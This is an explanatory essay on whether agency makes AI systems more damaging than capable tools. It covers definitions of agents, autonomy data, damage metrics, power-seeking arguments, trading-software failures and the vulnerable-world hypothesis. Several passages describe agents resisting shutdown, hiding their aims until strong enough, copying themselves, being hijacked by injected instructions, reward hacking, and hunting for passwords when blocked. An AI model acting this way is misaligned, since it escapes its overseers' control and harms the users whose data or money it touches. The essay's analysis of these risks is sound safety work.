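# Agentic and non-agentic AI: how much autonomy and goals add to the damage an AI system can do

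## What makes an AI system an agent, and how its damage is measured

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can be a tool or an agent. A tool returns an answer, a prediction or a design, and leaves the decision and action to a person. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself with limited supervision. For example, a chatbot that explains how to find a cheap flight is a tool, while a program that compares fares, picks one and pays for it is an agent. The same language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text) may be used in both.

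People who study the risks of AI disagree about how much this difference matters. Some hold that agency, the degree to which a system has the features of an agent, is what makes AI seriously dangerous. Others reply that a capable tool is already dangerous enough in the hands of someone who means harm. Some doubt that an AI acting alone could cause serious harm as easily as a person with AI help, since it would have more steps to complete and nobody to help it. Others think the dispute has little practical importance because people will build agents regardless of the danger.

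*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent, and the leading developers define the term differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is broad enough to arguably include a dishwasher. Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. Much recent work no longer draws a sharp line and treats agency as a matter of degree.

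### Four features and three conditions

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, grade agency by four features:

- **Underspecification:** how far a system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if its makers had built it to achieve some measurable objective.
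- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time in the service of a goal, or its predictions reach over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest. Underspecification is much greater in the second case, and so is planning, because what the system reads next depends on what it has just read. Directness of impact rises less, because the product is still a document that somebody has to read before it has much effect.

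The features matter most in combination. Many factory robots work for long stretches with no human operator, but Chan and colleagues do not consider them agentic, because the robots stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. They also insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people who build and run it.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, has the narrower purpose of identifying systems that might seek power over humans. It sets three conditions for them. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that the system uses a model of how the world works to form plans that serve its objectives, and carries them out. Strategic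 awareness means that this model lets the system predict, about as well as a human could, the effects of gaining or keeping power, for example by getting more computing power or trying to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense but has no strategic awareness, since it models only the game.

The two lists differ on capability and direct action. Carlsmith includes high capability in the definition of the worrying system, while Chan and colleagues leave it out. Chan and colleagues include directness of impact, which Carlsmith does not require. Under Carlsmith's definition, a system that can only answer questions is still an agentic planner if it chooses its answers in order to bring something about. A system that writes an excellent business plan because the prompt called for one does not qualify,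 since it is not pursuing anything by writing the plan. The question-answering planner complicates comparisons between tools and agents. It resembles a tool because a person still has to act on its answers, but any harm would come from its reasons for giving them.

That awkwardness touches an old dispute in philosophy about what makes something an agent. Some philosophers hold that an agent is something whose beliefs, desires or intentions cause what it does. Another view, made famous by Daniel Dennett, is that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. Carlsmith requires only that a system do something close enough to planning for people to predict its behaviour on that basis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, likewise require no human-like mental states, and give the example of a robot that crosses a room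 without holding beliefs about it that resemble a person's. Experimenters have started to study both behaviour and internal states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of what an agent does with probes that try to read its plans and its representation of its surroundings from the activity inside the network.

Researchers can compare the damage AI systems do without settling which theory of agency is right. If a program deletes a hospital's records, the loss is the same under either theory, and so is what it would have taken to stop the program. The dispute would matter if someone had to predict how a system would behave in circumstances nobody had yet observed, because examining its internals might reveal something its past behaviour had not.

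### Autonomy, goals and capability

People often use the word "agentic" without distinguishing between acting without approval, having goals and being capable. A system can easily have one of these properties without the others, and much of the disagreement about dangerous agents comes from people having different properties in mind.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as something the developer chooses, whatever the system is capable of. In their example, a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has high autonomy and very little agency. A system that has a web browser, a file store and the ability to run code, but stops to consult its user before continuing, has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

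Goals are separate again. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the capabilities it has towards the goal it has received. Their measure compares actual performance with what the system could have done at full stretch:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

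Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the system's average score, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the best average score a system with the same abilities could get. In one test, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using height measurements it knew were noisy. If random choice gives towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. The score measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has, so a weak model can score 1, while a highly capable model that makes little effort scores close to 0. Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one stage of a larger task. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current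 systems, but the distinction between ability and effort still applies.

The experimenter supplies the goal in this measure. "Having goals" can mean persistently pursuing a goal that somebody assigned or having one that nobody assigned, and an agent needs only the first to be useful. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, generally assumes that humans set the goals, and it distinguishes agency from self-motivation.

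Capability is how well a system performs a task, regardless of who chooses the task or acts on the result. It limits how much autonomy is sensible, but people don't grant autonomy in proportion to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asks the user to approve every action by default. New users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

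In the same study, Claude scored agents' actions for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and the two scores often diverged. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A closely supervised action with sodium can clearly do more damage than an unsupervised email. The exact averages are not very reliable, because Claude estimated the scores and some of the actions may have been simulations.

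### The agent loop

What turns a language model into an agent is mostly ordinary software around it. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and the loop is simple enough to describe in full. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

1. The software gathers the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, and sends it to the model.
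2. The model produces more text. This is either a final reply to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If it is a request, the software runs the command, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole thing back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model produces a reply instead of a request.

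A model only produces text, and the software around it carries out actions such as deleting a file or sending a message. A model in a chat window, with no software to act on its output, is a tool in the sense used above, because its text reaches a person who may or may not act on it. When the same model runs in a loop with access to a command line, the software executes the commands it writes.

The limits on that action are also largely outside the model. In Codex, the settings that decide which folders the agent may write to, and when it must ask permission, belong to the surrounding program, and a user can change them mid-conversation. Codex sandboxes only its own command-line tool, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to provide their own protection. One can therefore learn a lot about a system's autonomy without studying the model, and *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes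 scoring the code around the model without running it. For the same reason, the company that builds a product on a model, rather than the one that trained the model, often decides how agentic the product will be.

### One flaw, four levels

Suppose an engineer at a small company suspects a flaw in the customer login page. The engineer could use the same model in four ways.

The engineer might paste in the code and ask what is wrong with it. The model explains that the page passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so a visitor could insert database commands. The engineer then decides what to do. Or the engineer might ask for a test. The model writes a short program that would show whether the flaw is real, and the engineer reads it and runs it.

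With the model in an agent loop, the engineer can let it run the test itself. The engineer approves the test when prompted, the software runs it and returns the result to the model, and the model proposes another step. Finally, the engineer might turn off the permission prompts, type "secure this network" and leave the model to work unsupervised.

| What the model does | Who supplies the goal | Who supplies the plan | Who acts |
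|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the flaw | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| Writes a test | Engineer | Model drafts the test, engineer decides how to use it | Engineer |
| Runs the test after approval | Engineer | Mostly the model | Model, once the engineer agrees |
| Works from "secure this network" | Engineer in outline, model in detail | Model | Model |

Nothing in the table requires the model to get better at finding flaws. In the terms of Chan and colleagues, directness of impact increases sharply when the model starts running its own tests, and underspecification does when the instruction shrinks to three words. An agent given only those words could disconnect the payroll server and arguably have followed the instruction, because a network with nothing connected to it is very secure.

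Requiring an agent to ask permission sometimes makes a crucial difference. But Feng and colleagues point out that if a user can unlock the same result with one simple approval, an agent that needs approval carries similar risks to one that doesn't. An engineer who approves forty requests without reading them has exercised very little judgement. Human involvement also seems to decline as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, against 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that checking every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

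### Whose harm, and how much

So far the engineer means well. Arguments about damage mostly concern three less comfortable cases.

A person with a tool asks an AI system for knowledge or designs to help them do harm, then does the rest themselves. A person directing an agent tells it to carry out the harm. A rogue agent does harm that none of the people responsible for it asked for or approved. It need not be malicious or even have a goal of its own. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user asking a shopping assistant for the supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buying an expensive plane ticket to Japan. By this definition, that assistant is a rogue agent, though on a very small scale, and so is an agent that cuts off the payroll server. An agent can still be rogue when automatic approval is switched on, because permission to act is not approval of the harm.

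Separating the cases lets us see what agency contributes. A person using a tool and a person directing an agent have the same malicious intention, but the agent does work that the tool's user would have to do. The rogue agent case involves the same kind of system as the directed agent, but without a human who wanted the harm. In the two cases with a human attacker, the uplift is how much more that person can do with the AI system than with no AI system at all.

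How much damage a case involves can mean at least two things. The damage ceiling is the worst harm a system could do if everything went right for the attacker, or, for a rogue agent, if nothing got in its way. Expected damage is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. These can move in opposite directions. Take some invented figures for a single attempt:

| Case | Possible outcomes | Damage ceiling | Expected damage |
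|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a tool | 20% chance of $50m | $50m | $10m |
| Rogue agent | 4% chance of $50m, 1% chance of $400m | $400m | $6m |

The rogue agent's maximum damage is eight times that of the human with a tool, say because it can spread to more machines than one person could manage. Its expected damage is lower because it usually fails. The table is therefore consistent with the claim that agency makes AI more dangerous, if danger is measured by maximum damage, and with the claim that a human with a tool is the bigger worry, if it is measured by expected damage.

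With other figures, agency could raise both measures. For example, if a person directing an agent had a 30% chance of doing $50m of damage and a 1% chance of doing $400m, the expected damage would be $19m. The number of attempts also matters. If rogue incidents happened twice as often as attacks by people with tools, rogue agents would do more expected damage overall, $12m for every $10m from the people. Estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed are therefore of little use without an estimate of how many attacks there will be.

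Whether expected or worst-case damage deserves more weight depends on whether recovery from the worst case is possible. An insurer with thousands of clients can rely on expected damage, but a society facing a loss it could not undo has reason to care about the worst case even when it is unlikely. Worst-case damage is very hard to observe. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure helps in estimating how often agents cause irreversible damage, but it is almost no help in estimating how severe the worst of that damage could be.

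## The view that agency makes AI more damaging

People who think agency makes AI more dangerous are mostly worried about the worst case. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. They are concerned that humans could permanently lose control of AI agents more capable than any person, which they think could end in human extinction. They admit that the probability of this is very hard to estimate, but they know of no argument that rules it out, so they want developers to take the kind of precautions that biologists take with experiments on dangerous pathogens.

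In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) start with a more mundane kind of system, the agents that companies had begun to sell by the end of 2024. The team, from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, ranks systems in five levels by how much of the surrounding program the model controls. At the first level, the program only displays what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses which function to run, and at the fourth, whether to continue or stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and they think nobody should build systems that do this.

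They considered fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged that for most of them the risk rises with autonomy. For some, including efficiency, they expected the benefits to rise as well. They drew on product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research. They did not count incidents or measure losses, so their analysis gives reasons to expect more harm from more autonomy but does not estimate how much more.

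To see what agency itself adds to the danger, one has to compare the same model with and without the ability to act. Otherwise, the effects of agency are easily confused with those of capability. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. (A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances.) If intelligence is part of agency, then more agentic systems are more dangerous partly because they are smarter, which hardly anyone disputes. At least five things change when the same model is able to act. Two of them require only autonomy, and the others depend, at least in part, on the system having a goal.

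### What autonomy adds

The most obvious change is that no person reviews an action before it takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this is by design, since an agent that stopped for approval at every step would save its user little work. To show the value of a human check, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error only by comparing one warning system with another. Those computers were nothing like AI agents, so the case supports human checks on any automatic system where a mistake would be terrible. The check also worked because people had a second source of information. Someone who approves an agent's action after reading only the agent's own description of it is in a much weaker position.

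Without review, mistakes also accumulate, because each step builds on the result of the last. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps without an error, though the same arithmetic makes a long attack harder to complete. Outsiders can exploit the lack of review too. Mitchell and colleagues describe hijacking, in which a malicious third party gets instructions to an agent and makes it send out confidential information. A tool given the same instructions would produce strange text that its user would probably ignore, but an agent with access to a bank account could empty it.

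Autonomy also removes human attention as a limit on how many operations can run at once. A person using a tool has to read each answer and act on it, and can do that for only a few projects at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI can run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call this "supernumerosity" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments about catastrophic risk, and treat it as a route to power separate from being cleverer than people.

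Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at a break-in has a 2% chance of success. Someone who makes five attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If 200 agents make one attempt each, the chance is about 98%, and the expected number of successes is forty times higher. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model may well not be. A defence that stops one copy because of a weakness they all share will stop the other 199 too.

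Both changes are possible in a system without goals or plans, such as a badly written program that runs on a timer.

### What goals add

A system with a goal can persist when something blocks it. If an ordinary script lacks permission to open a file, it reports an error and stops. An agent whose task is to get the figures in that file might look for another copy, or for a colleague's password in old emails. It doesn't need a goal of its own to do this, only an assigned one. This persistence weakens defences that work by closing off one route. Bengio and colleagues observe that an agent doesn't have to find the best plan, because there will usually be several that are good enough. Mitchell and colleagues consider writing code the dangerous threshold partly for this reason. At the lower levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, and can block all contact with third parties. An agent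 that writes its own code may create a vulnerability that they never thought of.

More alarmingly, an agent might act against attempts to stop it. Most estimates of damage assume that the harm ends soon after somebody notices it. According to Bengio and colleagues, an agent with a strong drive to preserve itself would look for ways to avoid being switched off, and might copy itself to other computers, pay people to do things for it, or hack infrastructure. They say that while it was still weaker than humans, it would be rational for the agent to hide its aims and cooperate until it could win. They add that if it learned that a new version was about to replace it, it might act early, without much confidence that its plan would work. To do all this, the agent would need not only a goal but also an understanding that people can switch it off and what would happen if they did, which is close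 to what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

Finally, an agent may pursue a harmful goal that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues stress that the system they imagine is only trying to achieve its goals and does not hate people. Bales and colleagues describe two ways training can produce the wrong goal. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. One system, trained to win a boat race in a video game, was rewarded for points scored along the way, so it learned to steer in circles collecting points without finishing. Second, even if the reward is right, the system may learn a goal that fits it only during training. Another system learned to collect apples and avoid monsters in a virtual world, and it picked up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a world with no monsters, it kept collecting shields.

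An AI system doesn't need a goal to cause unintended harm. A shopping assistant that buys a plane ticket to Japan by mistake needs only the autonomy to make purchases. A system with a wrong goal will also work towards the harmful outcome, and may get round obstacles. Mistakes and wrong goals both widen the range of people who could cause an incident from deliberate attackers to anyone who runs an agent.

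### The power-seeking argument

Persistence, resistance and unchosen harm would be most dangerous together, in an agent that tried to gain power over people. The main reason for expecting such agents is an argument that Bales and colleagues call the Problem of Power-Seeking. Its core is short:

1. Capable AI agents will have goals.
2. Power helps with most goals. Power here includes money, computing resources, influence over people and simply staying switched on.
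3. So capable agents will tend to seek power, whatever their goals are.

The usual argument for the first premise is that goals are useful. Carlsmith argues that systems which competently pursue goals will be good at complicated tasks, so developers may build them deliberately, or goal pursuit may emerge in training without anyone intending it. Some theorists argue more abstractly that others could exploit any system that didn't behave as if it were maximising some quantity, and that a sufficiently advanced system would not let that happen. Bales and colleagues report that this argument is less straightforward than it looks. They also cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks it both possible and desirable to build very advanced AI with no goals in the relevant sense. Bengio and colleagues want to build AI of this kind. But Drexler's objection is about whether people need to build agents.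 It doesn't affect the question of how much damage agents could do, because agents by definition have at least assigned goals.

The second premise, known as instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final aims would find many of the same intermediate aims useful. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or rent computers to search for proofs.

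In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put this on a mathematical footing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their definition of the power an agent has in a given situation, or state, $s$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*$ is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in that state now, because power concerns the future. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The average, $\mathbb{E}$, covers all the goals the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. Power in this sense is how well placed an agent is to achieve its goal when that goal is unknown.

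Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, having more options means having more power. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places and stay in whichever it prefers. The agent cares about the long run and ranks the three outcomes. Shutdown comes first in two of the six possible rankings, and one of the places in the room comes first in the other four, so the agent avoids shutdown on most rankings. With nine places in the room, it would avoid shutdown on nine out of ten rankings.

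Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has more places than the room, the same counting implies that most agents will choose to go there and stay. If we accept that result, the danger has an easy fix. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but then counting states was never a good guide to what an agent would do. Thorstad adds that an actual agent has one set of values, and that how it would behave if someone shuffled them does not directly show how it will behave.

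The theorem is therefore a weak forecast of behaviour. The informal claim is stronger, because money and computing power are useful regardless of how anyone counts states.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has made a simpler objection, which Bales and colleagues take seriously. He argues that the convergence claim should be judged by whether power would help with the goals future systems will have, and that developers' intentions and training methods will greatly narrow those goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim contains at least some truth but may not predict much, because one can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. That description fits the superintelligent systems that worry Bengio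 and colleagues much better than it fits an agent that manages somebody's calendar.

Thorstad mainly disputes the step from power being useful to agents pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. An agent can find power useful and still not pursue it, or pursue only a little of it, as most people do when they ask for a salary. Catastrophe would require agents to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it.

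Defenders reply that a badly trained agent might lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. Thorstad accepts that training will go wrong to some degree, but doubts it will go that wrong, since the standard examples come from very simple systems and language models understand morality rather well. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because the model is old and answering a hypothetical question is very different from being halfway through a task with a shortcut available. But the example of the boat going round in circles is also weak evidence about superintelligence.

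Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system with truly general intelligence would reflect on its aims and revise the bad ones. Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their aims, though they regard the debate as unsettled.

### Short and bounded goals

The argument is much less persuasive for an agent with a small task and a deadline. Suppose an agent can earn one point a minute by working, or spend ten minutes acquiring extra computers and then earn three points a minute. With 12 minutes left, working straight away gives 12 points and acquiring the computers first gives 6. With 100 minutes left, the totals are 100 and 270. Acquiring the computers first gives more points only if more than 15 minutes remain. Turner and colleagues limited their conjecture about agents accumulating resources to agents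 with $\gamma$ close to 1, which care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons among their safeguards.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) contains a possible reply. Any goal that takes time is less likely to be achieved if someone switches the agent off before it has finished. Suppose an agent has to book a flight by five o'clock and its owner plans to shut it down at ten to five. If the agent counts missing the booking as a loss, it has some reason to avoid the shutdown, even without a general drive for power. This seems right, but the reason is weak, because the agent gains nothing by surviving past five and elaborate resistance would use up the time it needs for the booking. Bounded goals therefore seem to protect against long campaigns for power. They protect much less against damage in general, because a fast system can do a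 lot before its deadline.

### Knight Capital and the flash crash

Automated trading software can do a lot of damage without any of the features that make agents frightening. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the details.

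Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had filled the original. It still contained an old feature that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that stopped this feature and did not retest the feature. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old feature, so orders carrying that switch started the old feature on the missed server, and nothing stopped it from sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million completed trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares that it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others short.

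People were watching for much of this. The system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions building up but had no procedure for when to disconnect the system. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old feature on those too.

No single faulty program caused the flash crash of 6 May 2010. American share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell a further 5–6% within minutes, according to the SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They then rebounded and closed about 3% down. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, found "no one culprit". Markets were nervous, and one firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over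 $4 billion.

Berman (2011), an SEC official, says in *Market Structure* that the steady selling set off other programs until the contract had almost no buyers left. An automatic five-second pause halted that fall, but in individual shares automatic stops made matters worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to withdraw when prices moved too fast, and once they had withdrawn, sell orders met hardly any bids. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% away from where they had been shortly before, and the exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled them. The lasting damage was far less than a trillion dollars, though people sometimes call this a trillion-dollar crash.

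In both cases, a system acted faster than any person could, and nobody reviewed its actions. Neither system understood what it was doing, changed its plan or resisted being stopped. Knight's software would rank very low on the scale that Mitchell and colleagues use, because no AI model controlled any of it. Direct access and speed were enough to lose hundreds of millions of dollars, so when an AI agent with the same access does similar damage, its goals may have contributed little.

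A defender of the view could fairly answer that unreviewed action is part of agency, so Knight's loss is what they would expect. But software like Knight's differs from an agent with goals in how reliably safeguards can stop it. The SEC listed several basic precautions that Knight lacked, such as having a second person check the installation and automatically blocking orders once the firm's exposure got too high. The automatic block would probably have worked, because the software couldn't look for a way around it. It would be less certain to stop a capable agent that had to place another order to reach its goal. If goals add damage beyond what access and speed explain, the extra damage should appear in cases where an agent can look for ways around its limits.

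### What would show the view wrong

One could test this view by giving the same model the same task as a tool, as an agent with firm limits on its access and speed, and as an agent without those limits. If the limited agent did no more damage than the tool, most of the damage people blame on agency would be due to access and speed. The view would also be weaker if agents that ran into a limit nearly always stopped and reported it. The unauthorised attacks of 2026 provide some evidence from outside the laboratory.

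The two sides make opposite predictions about power-seeking. Thorstad expects serious mistakes about goals to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that current systems become more prone to misalignment and deception as developers train them with more computing power. If successive generations of more capable agents, working on long tasks, took unneeded resources or resisted shutdown less and less often, the evidence would favor Thorstad's view.

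Bengio and colleagues also expect a dangerous agent to behave well while it is weak, which makes their view hard to test. If they counted all good behaviour as evidence of danger, no record of behaviour could prove them wrong. They suggest testing for hidden aims by convincing an agent in a sealed-off environment that a new version is about to replace it, then seeing whether it tries to escape. An agent that stayed put might have seen through the trick, so the result would be most informative if researchers could also check, from the activity inside the network, whether the agent believed it was about to be replaced.

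## The view that a capable tool is dangerous enough

An AI system with no goals of its own, which shut down whenever somebody told it to, could still explain to a murderer how to kill a million people. Some people who worry about AI therefore think the debate shouldn't start with dangerous agents. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues this at length in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He writes about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. Nielsen finds it plausible that such systems would escape human control, but he thinks the danger depends instead on how much destructive power they make available, whether people or machines use it.

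The argument has four steps:

1. Deep understanding of nature serves good and bad ends alike, and people cannot acquire only the part that helps.
2. Nature may contain "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill most of it.
3. Systems that are very good at discovering truths would discover such recipes, perhaps centuries before people would have.
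4. Once enough people had access to a recipe, somebody would use it.

The system in this argument needs no goal beyond answering the question. Nielsen (2023) had already argued in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that superintelligence "purely as a tool" would greatly increase the power of individuals and groups, including destructive ones.

### Useful and dangerous knowledge

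Nielsen's main example of the first step is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern materials science and molecular biology, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. It is hard to see how physicists could have made the other advances possible without also making the weapons possible. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives a biological example. Some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, so their designers need to control how well a virus infects people and evades the immune system. Someone with that control could also make a virus more dangerous.

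Nobody is known to have found a recipe for ruin. One candidate is mirror bacteria, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some biologists think mirror bacteria would go unrecognised by immune systems and spread unchecked. In 2024 many of the scientists working towards mirror life published a warning about it and gave up the work. Another candidate is an easily made nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, spoke of a method so simple that he refused to describe it, though it still needed plutonium, which governments control.

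Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that great destruction need not be expensive, as many people feel it must be. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, and it can do billions of dollars of damage. Nielsen also argues that easy destruction on a far larger scale could be possible even though it has never happened by accident, because accidents try out only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, even over billions of years. Someone who understands the material can go straight to the dangerous arrangements. Nielsen worries about capability because a more capable system would direct this search better.

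AI companies already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and would probably do the same with superintelligence. Nielsen thinks such safeguards are unstable, because armed forces, open-source developers and people who value knowledge for its own sake will disagree about which truths are too dangerous. The safeguards are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic agent. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but others can train the model on it later.

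This reply is convincing for models that anyone can download and retrain. If a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer can screen requests and block the worst, so safeguards may hold until somebody less careful builds an equally good model. But screening accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He worried that rivals would save the money by dropping their filters, which nothing required them to keep.

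### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The second step of Nielsen's argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but it can't put a ball back.

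Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but only after people had destroyed several cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors abandon many of their cities and live under constant surveillance.

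More exactly, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
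- The world has no reliable way of solving global problems that require states to cooperate.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom describes other vulnerabilities besides easy nuclear weapons. In one, powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology, for example because whoever strikes first will win. In another, which resembles climate change, many people each gain from an action that does slight harm, but the combined harm is devastating. A technology might also carry a hidden danger that leads people to devastate civilisation by accident. A tool that speeds up research could bring about any of these sooner.

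The more damage one use of a technology does, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world where it takes five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort could produce a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

The number of people with access matters as much as the ease of use. Suppose $N$ people could attempt a catastrophic attack, a share $w$ of them are willing to, and each attempt succeeds with probability $q$. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

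$$P = 1-(1-wq)^N$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in a million is willing to attempt a catastrophe and 1% of attempts succeed. If only 10,000 experts have the ability, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 10,000. If AI advice gives 100 million people the ability, the chance rises to about 63%, without the AI becoming any more agentic.

These figures are based on the assumption that experts are as willing to attack as everyone else. Amodei, who begins by supposing that AI systems never go rogue, suspects that experts are less willing. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose. An AI system that could guide an ordinary person through the work would give the same ability to people with less to lose, so $w$ would rise along with $N$.

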